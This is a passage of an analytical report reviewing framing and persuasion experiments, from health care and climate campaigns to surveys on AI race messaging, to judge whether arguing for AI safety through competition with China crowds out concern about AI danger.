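
Several of these effects could occur at once and cancel each other out. Voting for testing could make her feel committed to AI safety while also convincing her that she cares mainly about China. An experiment could then find no overall effect even though both effects were real.

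In many framing experiments, participants only read some articles and answer questions. They aren't asked to vote for anything and have no history with the speaker, so the results provide little evidence about commitment, motive or trust. The results are much more informative about how a message changes the weight people give to different considerations, and how long that change lasts.

### Two messages, weeks apart

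When people read strong arguments from both sides in one sitting, the two frames tend to cancel out. Dennis Chong and James Druckman's 2010 experiments, which Druckman and colleagues summarize, tested what happens when time passes between the two frames. Participants read one frame about either the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, or a proposal to limit urban sprawl, and later read another, often from the opposite side. People who first read that limiting sprawl would preserve open space, and later that it would raise housing costs, came to oppose the limits.

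The most recent message usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But this pattern was weaker for the Patriot Act, and people who formed a strong opinion on first reading mostly kept it.

Lecheler and de Vreese found a similar result in a larger European experiment, reported in *What a Difference a Day Makes?* They tested repeated and competing news frames on 1,324 people, at delays from 15 minutes to two weeks. When the frames competed, the latest had the strongest effect on opinion. Repeating a frame did not consistently strengthen its effect, although it could when the two exposures were close together.

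If people always responded like this, the order of campaigners' arguments would hardly matter. The legislator would hear about China for two years and then about loss of control, and the second argument would displace the first. Opponents of a pause would get the same benefit if they visited her last.

### When people choose what to read

The participants in those experiments read whatever the experimenter gave them and had little reason to look for more. Druckman and colleagues thought this might explain why the first message's effect faded, so they ran an experiment in which some people could choose what to read.

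The study recruited 547 people, a mix of Northwestern University students and older local adults, for four weekly sessions between November 2010 and February 2011. The issue was whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. Articles in favour used an equality frame, about the poor care that low-income Americans and minorities received, while articles against used a cost frame. In a pretest, 54 people rated the two frames about equally effective, at 5.82 and 6.07 out of 7.

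Most participants read two health care articles with one frame in the first week and two with the opposite frame in the fourth. In each of the two weeks between, one group read eight articles on unrelated subjects such as 3-D films and college football. A second group read four more health care articles with the original frame and four unrelated articles. A third group had 15 minutes to read whatever they liked, or nothing, on a website of 35 articles, four with the original frame and four with the opposite one.

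The scores below are average support for government insurance on a scale from 1 to 7, after the first week's articles and after the fourth week's.

| The two middle weeks | Equality first, cost last | Cost first, equality last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about health care | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
| More articles with the first frame | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
| Free choice | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

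People who read nothing about health care at any point scored 4.90 and then 4.95.

The readers in the top row, who could not choose their articles, changed sides, as Chong and Druckman would have expected. In the other two rows, the final articles barely changed readers' opinions, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The people who chose their own reading held on to the first frame much as if the researchers had repeated it to them.

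The experiment had no group that read the final articles without having read earlier ones, so it cannot directly show how an earlier message compares with silence. The first week offers a rough substitute, since everyone was new to the material then. Equality articles raised support among these newcomers to between 5.43 and 5.63, about 0.6 above people who read nothing about health care.

Captive readers who had read about cost first ended at 5.35, nearly as high as the newcomers. They moved 1.60 points, more than twice as far as the newcomers, because they started lower. Readers with a free choice ended at 3.95 and moved only 0.21 points. For them, the first message lowered the final score by about a point and a half compared with newcomers, and it cut the effect of the equality articles to about a third.

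Results from the opposite order hint that the first message had some lasting effect even on captive readers. Cost articles brought newcomers down to between 3.50 and 3.75, while captive readers who had first read about equality fell only to 4.47. This is weak evidence because it compares different people in different weeks, with roughly 50 in each group.

Some psychologists suspect that the effect of a negative reason is harder to undo than that of a positive one. The health care results slightly support this, but only for readers who had repetition or free choice. With free choice, readers who began with the negative frame, cost, kept 86% of their initial distance from people who read nothing about health care. Those who began with the positive frame, equality, kept 36% and were no longer reliably above that group. With repetition, the figures were 81% and 62%. Among readers who had neither,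 the negative frame's effect disappeared completely. It is hard to say which AI frame would benefit, because "we will lose to China" and "we will lose control" are both negative.

### Why choice reversed the result

Druckman and colleagues explain the reversal as motivated reasoning, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks and to judge other evidence harshly. A person forms an opinion from the first article, picks more articles that agree with it, becomes more certain, and then dismisses the opposing article when it arrives.

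In one study, people who had read equality articles in the first week chose about one more equality article than cost article in each of the next two sessions. People who had read cost articles chose about 0.7 and 0.8 more cost articles than equality articles in those sessions, and people who had seen both frames or neither chose evenly. Certainty rose by 0.7 to 1.1 points (the paper describes the scale as having five points in one place and seven in another) in the groups that saw a single frame and then either saw it repeated or could choose what to read. Those groups also rated the final articles as less effective, but the captive readers did not.

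Druckman and colleagues tested the idea in a more realistic setting, following 48 Illinois voters for five months outside the laboratory. In May 2010, each voter looked at a mock-up of one congressional candidate's website, either that of Jan Schakowsky, the Democrat, or that of Joel Pollak, her Republican opponent. By October, 57% of those who had seen Schakowsky's site had looked for information about her, compared with 24% of those who had seen Pollak's. For information about Pollak, the figures were 68% among those who had seen his site and 9% among those who had seen hers. People who had looked for more about the candidate whose site they saw also changed their voting intentions less. The sample is tiny, and the study can't prove that searching kept opinions stable, but the pattern matches the health care experiment over a much longer gap.

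The weak point in the explanation is that people's reading differed so little. Participants with a free choice opened more than eight articles a session, and on average only about one of them used either of the two health care frames. One extra article a week seems a small cause for an opinion so resistant to change. The articles people chose in the third week were only weakly related to their final opinion. Certainty also rose among people who had seen both frames in the first week and then read both evenly. Perhaps spending a few weeks on a subject is enough to settle whatever opinion a person holds at the time.

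Either way, the two kinds of audience differ in what happens between the messages. A voter who hears one remark about China and then ignores AI for a month resembles the captive readers, even though she is free to read anything she likes, and the next message will probably replace the last. Druckman and colleagues cite a field experiment in Texas in which political advertisements moved opinion at once, but the effect soon vanished. The experiment took place at the start of a year-long campaign, when few voters had any reason to look for more information.

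The legislator, by contrast, heard the competitive frame repeatedly from her visitors for two years, and her staff chose what else to read about AI. This evidence suggests that the first reason she heard will last. That conclusion is uncertain because Lecheler and de Vreese found no consistent benefit from repetition, and because the health care participants knew that the debate affected their own lives. Druckman and colleagues expected different results on an issue that people cared about less. They also point to research on fictional candidates in which enough contrary information overcame people's first impressions.

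### From one issue to another

In all of these experiments on competing frames, the second message contradicted the first. The legislator's visitors agree about testing and differ only in their reasons. The health care results therefore apply to her most directly when someone asks for a pause, because concern for the lead and concern about danger then conflict.

Another part of the health care experiment is closer to her situation. Druckman and colleagues also asked participants about six other issues. They expected the frames to affect views on two of these, immigration and taxes, because both involve equality and cost. After the first week, people who had read that American health care was unequal were more favourable to immigration and to taxes for government services than people who had read nothing about health care. Articles about cost mostly had the opposite effect. The researchers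 had not yet shown these participants an article about immigration, so this is spillover in the strict sense.

Opinions on immigration and taxes followed the same pattern as opinions on health care. By the fourth week, captive readers' opinions had reversed, while the other groups' opinions had kept their first direction. Some of these later differences are statistically weak, and people with a free choice could by then have read articles that applied the same frames to immigration. The effect did not carry over to same-sex marriage, education spending, the environment or defence.

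One explanation is that people connect their opinions on health care, immigration and taxes, so a change in one changes the others. The other is that they learned a standard, such as "what will this cost us?", and applied it to the next question. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The second is the reason to worry about the legislator, who may have learned to judge every AI bill by its effect on the lead over China. The experiment does suggest that people apply a learned standard only to questions it fits, and the legislator's standard fits a pause very well.

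The researchers also offered to email participants more information about health care. People who had read repeated articles or chosen their own were less likely to accept, except for those who chose freely and had seen neither frame at the start. This is weak evidence against the hope that messages about competition will leave people curious about the rest of AI safety, though participants may just have been tired of health care after four weeks.

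### What people heard before the experiment began

Participants have usually heard other messages in ordinary life before they receive the "first message" in a study. This earlier exposure is called pretreatment, and it can make a powerful frame look ineffective. Suppose news reports have already shifted everyone's weights to 0.3 on danger and 0.7 on the lead. Researchers then show the competitive frame to half their sample and nothing to the other half. Both groups score -1.2 on a pause, so the researchers find no effect. A campaigner might conclude that competition talk does no harm, even though it had already done harm through the news reports before the study began.

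Pretreatment causes a different problem when people have followed a subject long enough to form firm opinions. For them, the experiment's first message may be a late counter-frame, which they will resist as the health care readers resisted the final articles. If they can choose what to read between sessions, they may choose based on their existing opinions. People with weak opinions who can't choose what they read are easier to persuade, but they may also see the news between sessions, and a strong story could override the effect of either message.

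As a precaution, researchers usually study obscure subjects, such as the regulation of hog farms, because participants are unlikely to encounter them elsewhere. This makes it easier to tell what caused a change in opinion, but it also selects subjects on which people hold weak opinions. A long series of such experiments will make public opinion look easier to change than it is on subjects people follow.

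Health care was a familiar issue, so Druckman and colleagues took account of news coverage outside the experiment. They examined 387 *New York Times* articles from the year before the reforms became law and found the cost frame in 73% of them and the equality frame in 6%. They then ran the experiment at a quieter time, when the newspaper's main news section carried about five articles a week on health care reform, compared with 16 a year earlier. A federal judge ruled part of the new law unconstitutional during the study, but they found no effect from the ruling. The stable scores of the people who read nothing about health care also suggest that outside news had little effect during those weeks.

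We can't infer anything about the years before from that stability. The cost articles moved newcomers about twice as far as the equality articles, roughly 1.2 points compared with 0.6, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made a frame less effective. One reason may be that average support started above the middle of the scale and had more room to fall. Another may be that people can know an argument well and still need to be reminded of it. So researchers can't assume that a common frame has stopped working, or that a null result means it never worked.

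By autumn 2026, a participant in an American experiment on AI could already have heard the president promise to dominate the technology and read that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Even a control group that received no message from the researchers could therefore have been influenced by earlier messages. Leicht thought that politicians had no settled opinions about AI in 2023 but had formed them by 2025. If he was right, an experiment that found a large effect in 2023 and an exact repeat that found none in 2026 could both be correct.

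## What environmental campaigns found

Campaigners who want households to use less electricity can say that it will cut carbon emissions or that it will cut bills. Both are true, but many prefer to talk about bills because that should also persuade people who don't care about the climate. Advocates of climate policy have used arguments about national security, public health and jobs for the same reason. The environment is the original reason in these campaigns, as danger is in arguments for AI safety, while money and national security are instrumental reasons.

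None of the experiments below measures later receptiveness directly. Some come close by measuring spillover to another behaviour, or to an opinion the message never mentioned. Most of the rest measure what people think of a climate policy immediately after reading a reason for it.

### Car-sharing and the recycling bin

Evans, Maio and colleagues tested whether reading about car-sharing affected students' recycling. In the first experiment, described in Cardiff University's *Environmental behaviour* (2012), 80 students read that car-sharing saves money, that it is good for the environment, or neither. At the end of the session, they had to throw away an information sheet. The room contained a small metal bin, like those used for general waste, and a tall cardboard container with a large recycling logo.

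*Another study finds "green" behavior complicated* (Resource Recycling, 2012) reports that 89% of the students who had read about the environment recycled the sheet, compared with 45% of the control group and half of those who had read about money. Nobody had mentioned recycling, so the environmental group's extra 44 percentage points are spillover. The money group recycled about as much as the control group, which had read neither reason, so the money reason did not reduce recycling, but its rate was 39 points below the environmental group's.

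People who heard financial reasons for car-sharing were less inclined to recycle than those who heard environmental reasons, but no less inclined than those who heard neither. People have often described this result as worse than it was. The university's own announcement began by saying that promoting the financial benefits of car-sharing "can inhibit" other green behaviours. In a later paper on environmental campaigns, Bolderdijk and colleagues cited the car-sharing work as a sign that selfish reasons may make people less inclined to recycle.

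The second experiment had 50 students and added a group that read both reasons. This group recycled no more than the control group, although the students who read only about the environment again recycled more. That should concern campaigners who hope to appeal to everyone by mentioning both reasons. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 12 or 13 students. With groups of 12, even a difference of 11 recyclers to 6 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Reading about the environment could therefore have increased recycling considerably in the group that read both reasons without the experiment detecting it.

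Evans and colleagues also let students choose between scrap and new paper, and between an energy-saving computer setting and a faster one. The car-sharing messages had no significant effect on either choice. The researchers suggested that students may not have seen these as environmental choices, or may have been reluctant to change the settings on a laboratory computer. That is plausible, but only one of the three measures showed an effect. The experiments also measured behavior within a single session, so they can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

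### Electricity tips in Germany

Steinhorst and Matthies (2016), in *Monetary or environmental appeals for saving electricity?*, followed people for much longer. They randomly assigned customers of a German energy provider to three groups. Two groups received a continuing series of tips on saving electricity, one with the possible savings in euros and the other with them in carbon dioxide. The control group received no tips. After four months, 333 customers rated the acceptability of several low-carbon policies, and 258 did so after nine months.

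This trial is more like the legislator's case than the other environmental trials here are. It starts with a small request that almost anyone can accept for either reason, and ends months later with a judgement on public policy.

Before the tips began, Steinhorst and Matthies had asked customers how personally obliged they felt to save electricity for the environment's sake. Those who felt a strong obligation generally found the policies more acceptable. Within this group, customers who had received the carbon tips found the policies more acceptable than those who had received euro tips or no tips. So the carbon tips produced spillover by strengthening the concern of people who already cared about the environment. Steinhorst and Matthies warn that an appeal to money risks "inhibiting positive spillover effects", by which they mean a missed increase in acceptance rather than a decrease.

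*Effects of Monetary Versus Environmental Information Framing* (2018) tested crowding out more directly, in a trial with 657 customers of a local German provider. Researchers randomly assigned the customers to receive tips framed in euros, tips framed in carbon, or no tips. They measured intentions to save electricity, changes in behaviour, and intrinsic motivation, here the wish to protect the environment for its own sake.

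| Outcome | Euro tips compared with no tips | Carbon tips compared with no tips |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to save electricity, after nine months | Higher | Higher |
| Environmental motivation | Not reduced | Higher |
| Change in behaviour (285 customers) | No effect | No effect |

The middle row shows forgone spillover without crowding out. Compared with receiving no tips, the carbon tips raised customers' motivation, while the euro tips neither raised nor lowered it.

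Both kinds of tip raised intentions. The carbon tips worked through the extra motivation, while the euro tips must have worked some other way, presumably through the savings. The paper therefore recommends the environmental frame for behaviour that people must keep up after it stops saving them money, and otherwise treats the two frames as equally effective. The similar question for AI safety is whether a reason to support it would still hold if safety began to reduce the country's lead in AI. As long as safety helps the country keep its lead, the choice of reason may make little practical difference.

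The two German papers describe such similar designs that some customers may appear in both, so they may not be independent evidence. The behavioural result is also hard to interpret, because it comes from only 285 people and tips are a weak intervention. Stronger interventions can reduce household electricity use. *Switching Off* (2025) describes a field experiment with 422 households in Singapore, in which those that received tips together with feedback reports and savings goals used 16% less electricity than the control group.

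Spillover can also be negative, whatever the reason for the first action. A household that has switched off its lights may feel that it has done its share, and a legislator who has voted for AI testing may feel the same about AI. Truelove, Carrico and colleagues (2014) review both positive and negative spillover in *Positive and negative spillover of pro-environmental behavior*. So if a first request succeeds but concern doesn't rise, a campaigner can't assume that the frame is the cause.

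### When money weakens the request itself

*Advertising Energy Saving Programs* (Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether appealing to financial savings makes people more willing to enrol in the programme itself. The researchers showed 1,172 Americans who paid electricity bills an advertisement for an energy-saving programme. It promised to "reduce your electricity bill", to "reduce your environmental impact", or both, with realistic savings of 5%. Readers rated how likely they were to enrol, from 1 to 8, and explained their answer in their own words.

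| Advertisement emphasised | Average willingness to enrol | Gave an environmental reason | Gave a monetary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 6.16 | 24.2% | 41.3% |
| Money | 5.74 | 12.2% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.89 | 16.7% | 43.5% |

The environmental advertisement did better than the monetary one by 0.27 standard deviations. This difference is small, but it counts against the idea that money is the safe choice. Adding the monetary reason to the environmental advertisement also made it slightly worse, by 0.17 standard deviations.

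The last column suggests why. Readers were about equally likely to mention money whichever advertisement they saw, so the point about their bills was apparently not new to them. But they were half as likely to mention the environment after the monetary advertisement as after the environmental one. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that money "might, indeed, best be left unsaid".

The experiment can't establish that the fall from 24.2% to 12.2% was crowding out, because it had no group that saw an advertisement giving no reason to save energy. The researchers left this group out because they thought that any energy programme has to offer some motive. Perhaps 12% of people mention the environment unprompted, in which case the monetary advertisement didn't reduce mentions of it. In a supplementary test with 235 people, a plain appeal to "save energy" seemed to work much like the monetary one.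 That result slightly favours forgone spillover, though people may read "save energy" as "save money".

Liberals and moderates preferred the environmental advertisement by 0.44 and 0.50 points, and there was no sign that the monetary one made up for this by gaining support among conservatives, the group an instrumental frame is usually expected to win over. Conservatives rated the monetary advertisement 5.72 and the environmental one 5.88. This difference wasn't significant, and with only 232 conservatives, the experiment could have missed a modest preference either way.

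Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, found that a money message did worse than a neutral one. They put signs by the pumps at a petrol station in Blacksburg, Virginia, offering coupons for a free tyre check. Properly inflated tyres save fuel, so a sign could truthfully mention either the environment or money. Over 22 days, customers took 11 coupons from the environmental sign, 7 from a neutral sign, 5 from a safety sign and none from the money sign, which read "Do you care about your finances?"

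The researchers think people would rather see themselves as green than greedy. In a separate survey of 98 drivers, those who imagined obeying an environmental sign expected to feel slightly better than those who imagined obeying a financial one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The petrol station result rests on 23 coupons. Even if it is right, it shows only that the money reason put drivers off the tyre check the sign asked for, not whether they cared any less about the environment afterwards. Bolderdijk and colleagues expected money to work better as a reason where the savings are large and people don't already know about them, as with home insulation. A tyre check saves very little, while the benefit claimed in an argument about the balance of power with China is much larger.

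Offers of money have had larger effects than messages. Schwartz and colleagues cite an older study in which 50.8% of Swiss respondents supported a nuclear waste store near their homes, but only 24.6% did when the proposal came with compensation. This result doesn't readily apply to instrumental frames, because an offer of money may feel like a bribe, whereas the legislator's visitors only told her about a benefit to the country.

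### National security as a reason for climate policy

Presenting climate change as a national security threat was meant to reach conservatives whom environmental arguments had failed to persuade, but one early test was discouraging. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, and several colleagues gave Americans news articles that presented climate change as a threat to the environment, to public health or to national security. According to a summary by McCright and colleagues, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. Readers who already doubted or dismissed climate change reacted especially angrily to the security article. They may have felt that the writer was using their concern for national security to push a claim they rejected.

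"National security" can mean several things. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, distinguished instability abroad, threats close to home, and dependence on other countries for energy. Energy dependence had the strongest effect in their survey experiment, but it raised Republicans' scores on both outcomes and lowered Democrats'. Singh and Swanson, in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, compared security, human rights and environmental frames. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, though there were some differences between partisan and ideological groups.

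A frame's effect also depends on the policy it is used to promote. McCright and colleagues describe a British experiment by Lockwood that compared an energy-security frame with a climate frame for three policies. The security frame raised support for expanding renewable energy, which does make a country less dependent on imported fuel. It made no difference to support for energy-efficiency rules or for helping developing countries with climate change. An economic frame lowered support for renewables, probably because people suspected that the new jobs would go abroad. People seem to have considered whether each policy would deliver the promised benefit, and a legislator who hears the China argument used for testing and then for a pause would probably do the same.

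### When opponents answer back

Most of these experiments give people one message and no opposing message. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) included both. The researchers gave 1,591 Americans, recruited online, one of ten invented news articles each. Every article briefly mentioned a scientific report and calls to reduce emissions. Most then added about 300 words on why reducing emissions would help the economy, national security or public health, or would be a way to care for God's creation. Half of the ten articles ended with 142 words of climate change denial.

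The economic and security frames persuaded people of the specific claims they made. On a 7-point scale, readers of the security article rated the effect of emissions cuts on national security one point higher than readers of the basic article did. The gain was 0.66 points when denial followed the security argument. The economic frame raised ratings of the effect on the economy by 1.16 points without denial and 0.83 with it.

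These gains hardly spread to other views about climate change. McCright and colleagues also measured whether people believed in human-caused climate change, trusted the science, expected serious consequences and supported cutting emissions soon. The economic frame raised support for emissions cuts, but no other frame produced a significant gain on any of the four measures. A reader could therefore learn that emissions cuts are good for national security without becoming more worried about the climate. Overall, the researchers found little or no effect on climate beliefs, so the frames did not obviously crowd out those beliefs either, at least in the few minutes the experiment lasted.

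Denial did spread, and mainly among conservatives. The researchers' model lets its effect on support for emissions cuts depend on ideology, which they scored from 1 for extremely conservative to 7 for extremely liberal:

effect of denial = -0.76 + (0.12 × ideology score)

This gives -0.64 points for an extremely conservative reader, -0.28 for a moderate, and +0.08, or practically nothing, for an extremely liberal one. One short denial passage therefore changed the general views of the people the security frame was meant to reach more than 300 words about security did.

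McCright and colleagues think denial worked because Americans were already familiar with it. The denial passage also disputed that there is a problem, while the positive frames argued that solving it would bring other benefits. A listener who accepts only the argument about benefits has little to say when told that the danger isn't real. This second explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

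### The same average, different supporters

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, by Bernauer and McGrath, reports two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. The messages justified climate policy by the risks of climate change, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. None of the three alternatives to the risk argument reliably raised support for government policy, people's own intentions to act or their willingness to act as environmental citizens, either overall or among climate sceptics. Among people who thought that climate change wasn't serious, the larger estimated effects on policy support were negative but not statistically significant.

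They had copied parts of an earlier, more hopeful study by Bain and colleagues but did not reproduce its results. They attribute this largely to pretreatment, meaning that Americans had already heard many claims about climate policy before the study. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification because time, money and public attention are limited, and a campaign that uses them on an unproven justification has less left for the original one.

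This advice goes somewhat beyond the data. If two reasons do equally well, a campaigner loses no immediate support by using either. The Cardiff and German results strengthen the argument for the risk frame, because in them only the environmental reason produced a gain in another area. But those gains came from students and electricity customers, whereas Bernauer and McGrath's respondents were judging climate policy directly.

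A large recent experiment shows how an average effect of zero can arise. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Half read about floods, droughts and the need to avoid future effects of climate change, and the other half read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to secure energy supplies. Everyone then rated the same three European policies, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax.

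The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that the energy security introduction would produce more support than the climate one. Average support was nearly the same, at 4.79 out of 7 with the security introduction and 4.76 with the climate one. But they had also asked people which recent crisis had most changed how they looked at their future, and the answers predicted which reason people preferred.

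| Crisis the person ranked first | Share of people | Effect of the climate frame compared with the security frame | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24.2% | +0.24 | +0.058 |
| Energy, after the invasion of Ukraine | 17.4% | +0.09 | +0.016 |
| Covid-19 | 17.2% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | -0.17 | -0.034 |
| Economy | 21.3% | -0.32 | -0.067 |

The last column adds up to about -0.03, the average effect. A campaigner who switched from climate to energy security would gain support among people who worried about the economy or immigration and lose a similar amount among people who worried about the climate. If the second group contains her volunteers and donors, the switch may hurt her campaign even though the gains and losses are about equal.

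Lindahl and colleagues think people responded to reasons that matched their main concern. But people who ranked the energy crisis first don't fit this interpretation. They should have liked the energy-security frame best, but if anything they leaned towards the climate frame, and the difference was too small to draw a conclusion from. The two introductions also differed in more than their reasons, since the climate version mentioned food shortages and higher food prices. Because everyone read one of the two introductions, there is no way to tell whether the climate frame encouraged people concerned about climate or the energy-security frame put them off.

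Another experiment casts some doubt on the matching theory. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) based frames on party manifestos and real political debates and compared them with a neutral version. Messages that matched a voter's ideology did not raise support for climate policies. A left-green message lowered support among left-leaning voters, perhaps because they felt pushed. *The appeal of climate program framing depends on climate beliefs* (Hunt and Hillis, 2025) tested frames on American agricultural producers and found that the appeal varied with their beliefs about the climate. The audience clearly matters, but its effect is harder to predict than the advice to speak to people's values suggests.

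### Nisbet changes his mind

Nisbet had been one of the leading advocates of reframing. In 2007 he and the journalist Chris Mooney urged scientists, in the journal *Science*, to present climate change in ways that mattered to different audiences. They suggested, for example, working with clergy on the moral duty to act, or with entrepreneurs on investment in clean energy. Nisbet later admitted that nobody had tested at the time whether this would work for climate change.

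Nisbet withdrew much of that advice in July 2019, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*. After dozens of studies, he called himself "a skeptic" and thought it had been a mistake to encourage social scientists to help fine-tune messages for policy goals. Some results had been promising, including his own on public health and a study of ferry passengers near Seattle. In the ferry study, right-leaning people supported more regulation of fossil fuels when they read about risks to human health instead of ecosystems. But James Druckman, of the health care experiment, had pointed out that such studies left out the competing arguments people hear in real life. Nisbet accepted that this probably made the effects look larger than they were.

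He had also served on a National Academies committee that in 2017 found "conceptual murkiness" in the research and confusingly mixed results. Reviews that pooled dozens of studies of health messages found that describing a choice in terms of gains or losses had little or no effect on whether people took precautions such as using sunscreen or getting vaccinated.

Nisbet complains that reframing often fails to persuade. He doesn't claim that it makes people less receptive later, so critics of competitive frames for AI safety can't cite him as evidence of crowding out. He now recommends conversations that begin with shared identities and goals, and still sees a use for frames in them. Such conversations are more like a series of visits to a legislator than an advertisement. He offers this approach as advice and describes no experiments that tested it.

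### How much weight the evidence can bear

The studies support some claims much better than others.

| Claim | How well supported | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| An environmental reason can improve attitudes or behaviour that the message never mentioned | Moderately | The gain appeared in the Cardiff experiments and the German trials, but not on every measure |
| A money reason produces less of that gain | Moderately | The same studies compared both reasons with a control group |
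| A money reason leaves people caring less than if they had heard nothing | Poorly | The most direct test found no such fall |
| Security and other substitute reasons raise average support for climate policy | Poorly | Large experiments found little or no average gain |
| Different audiences respond to the same reason in different ways | Fairly well | Several experiments found splits, though not always along the same lines |

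Small samples are a problem mainly in the studies that matter most for later receptiveness. Lindahl and colleagues had more than 12,000 people for an immediate effect, while Steinhorst and Matthies had 258 left after nine months. If those 258 were split equally into three groups, a trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between Schwartz's environmental and monetary advertisements. If all 657 customers in the 2018 trial answered the motivation questions, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. It could easily have missed a smaller fall, so its finding of no reduction doesn't show that a reduction is impossible.

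Evans and colleagues repeated their recycling result once, with fewer students. The German work found a similar pattern with different people and outcomes, which is more reassuring than another car-sharing experiment would have been. However, Bernauer and McGrath failed to reproduce an encouraging result even when they used much of the original wording, and they suspected that many null findings never get published. If they are right, published studies exaggerate the effects of frames, including the harmful ones.

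The German trials followed people for up to nine months, longer than any other study here. Customers kept receiving tips during that time, so the results show the effect of a continuing campaign but not how long the effect of one message lasts. The policy experiments measured opinions almost immediately, so they provide little evidence about later receptiveness.

Opinion and behaviour don't always match either. Recycling a sheet of paper is real behaviour, but it takes little effort when the right bin is in the room. Accepting a low-carbon policy in a survey is closer to what an advocate wants from a citizen, but it commits the respondent to nothing. The German researchers found no change in customers' behaviour from either the euro tips or the carbon tips.

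## What studies of AI messages and polls show

Researchers who test messages about AI usually give people something to read, ask a few questions and never contact them again. None of the experiments below gave people one argument for AI safety and then measured how far a later argument moved them, so they can't show how two years of talk about China affected the legislator. They do help answer smaller questions, such as whether talk of an AI race changes which policies people want, and whether worry about one AI danger reduces worry about another. Polls help show whether the public needs to hear about China at all before it will support safety.

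### An early test of race talk

Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of American opinion on AI in 2019, and its chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment on arms-race messages. Some respondents read no article, and the rest read one of three short ones:

- The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
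- The war-risk article quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if the United States lost some of its advantages as a result.

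Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

The nationalist article had no measurable effect, but this is limited reassurance for the legislator's early visitors. Zhang and Dafoe had told all participants, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Because of this pretreatment, the comparison group had already heard the article's premise, and the experiment compared a lot of race talk with a little. The article also argued for spending more on AI, not for making it safe, and an argument that safety helps the country win might work differently.

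The war-risk result is less certain than it looks, because the common-humanity article gave the same warning and had no clear effect. Perhaps Musk was more convincing than Hawking, or the appeal to all people weakened the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two policies make six comparisons, and even if no article had any real effect, at least one comparison would look significant at the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

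Many respondents did not see cooperation and more military investment as alternatives. Agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (-0.05), and 29% of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment. People who had read the war-risk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives, and Zhang and Dafoe suggested that future messages should explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely. If many people miss such conflicts, a competitive frame might reduce support for a slowdown only slightly until somebody points out, as opponents will, that slowing down could mean losing the lead. The experiment can't test this because respondents answered everything in one survey and never heard a second argument.

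### Good news and bad news about AI

Framing AI as a competition implies that AI is worth having. Listeners who come to think better of AI might also be less keen to regulate it, even if the speaker was asking for safety rules.

In a university-funded American experiment in May 2024, one group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A second group read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a third read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The roughly 3,000 participants then answered questions on 7-point scales.

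| Opinion | Good news compared with no article | Bad news compared with no article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects | +0.40 | -0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | -0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

Good news made people like AI more without making them less willing to regulate it. Bad news had larger effects. It increased support for caution before release, which is fairly close to what campaigners for a slowdown want. It also lowered trust in science generally, which few safety campaigners would welcome.

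The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the third group had no article to read. The two groups of readers therefore contained fewer careless respondents, which could account for some of the differences. The bad news was also mostly about ordinary harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so its message was much broader than the risk frame.

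*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI's environmental impact on 2,142 Americans. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. Readers who have just learned that AI is good for the environment may see less need for regulation. It is unclear whether "AI will keep America strong" would have the same effect, because neither this experiment nor the previous one mentioned national strength or offered it as a reason for safety, and both measured only immediate opinion.

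Very short messages seem to have less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, examined how brief texts and pictures affect support for AI. Support for developing AI was 59% after a positive sentence, 55% after a negative one that mentioned the end of humanity, and 58% after neither. A legislator who hears an argument in forty meetings has far more exposure to it than the people in this study had to these messages.

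### Whether one worry pushes out another

Critics have long said that extinction warnings crowd out concern about the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 British.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with short opening texts. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

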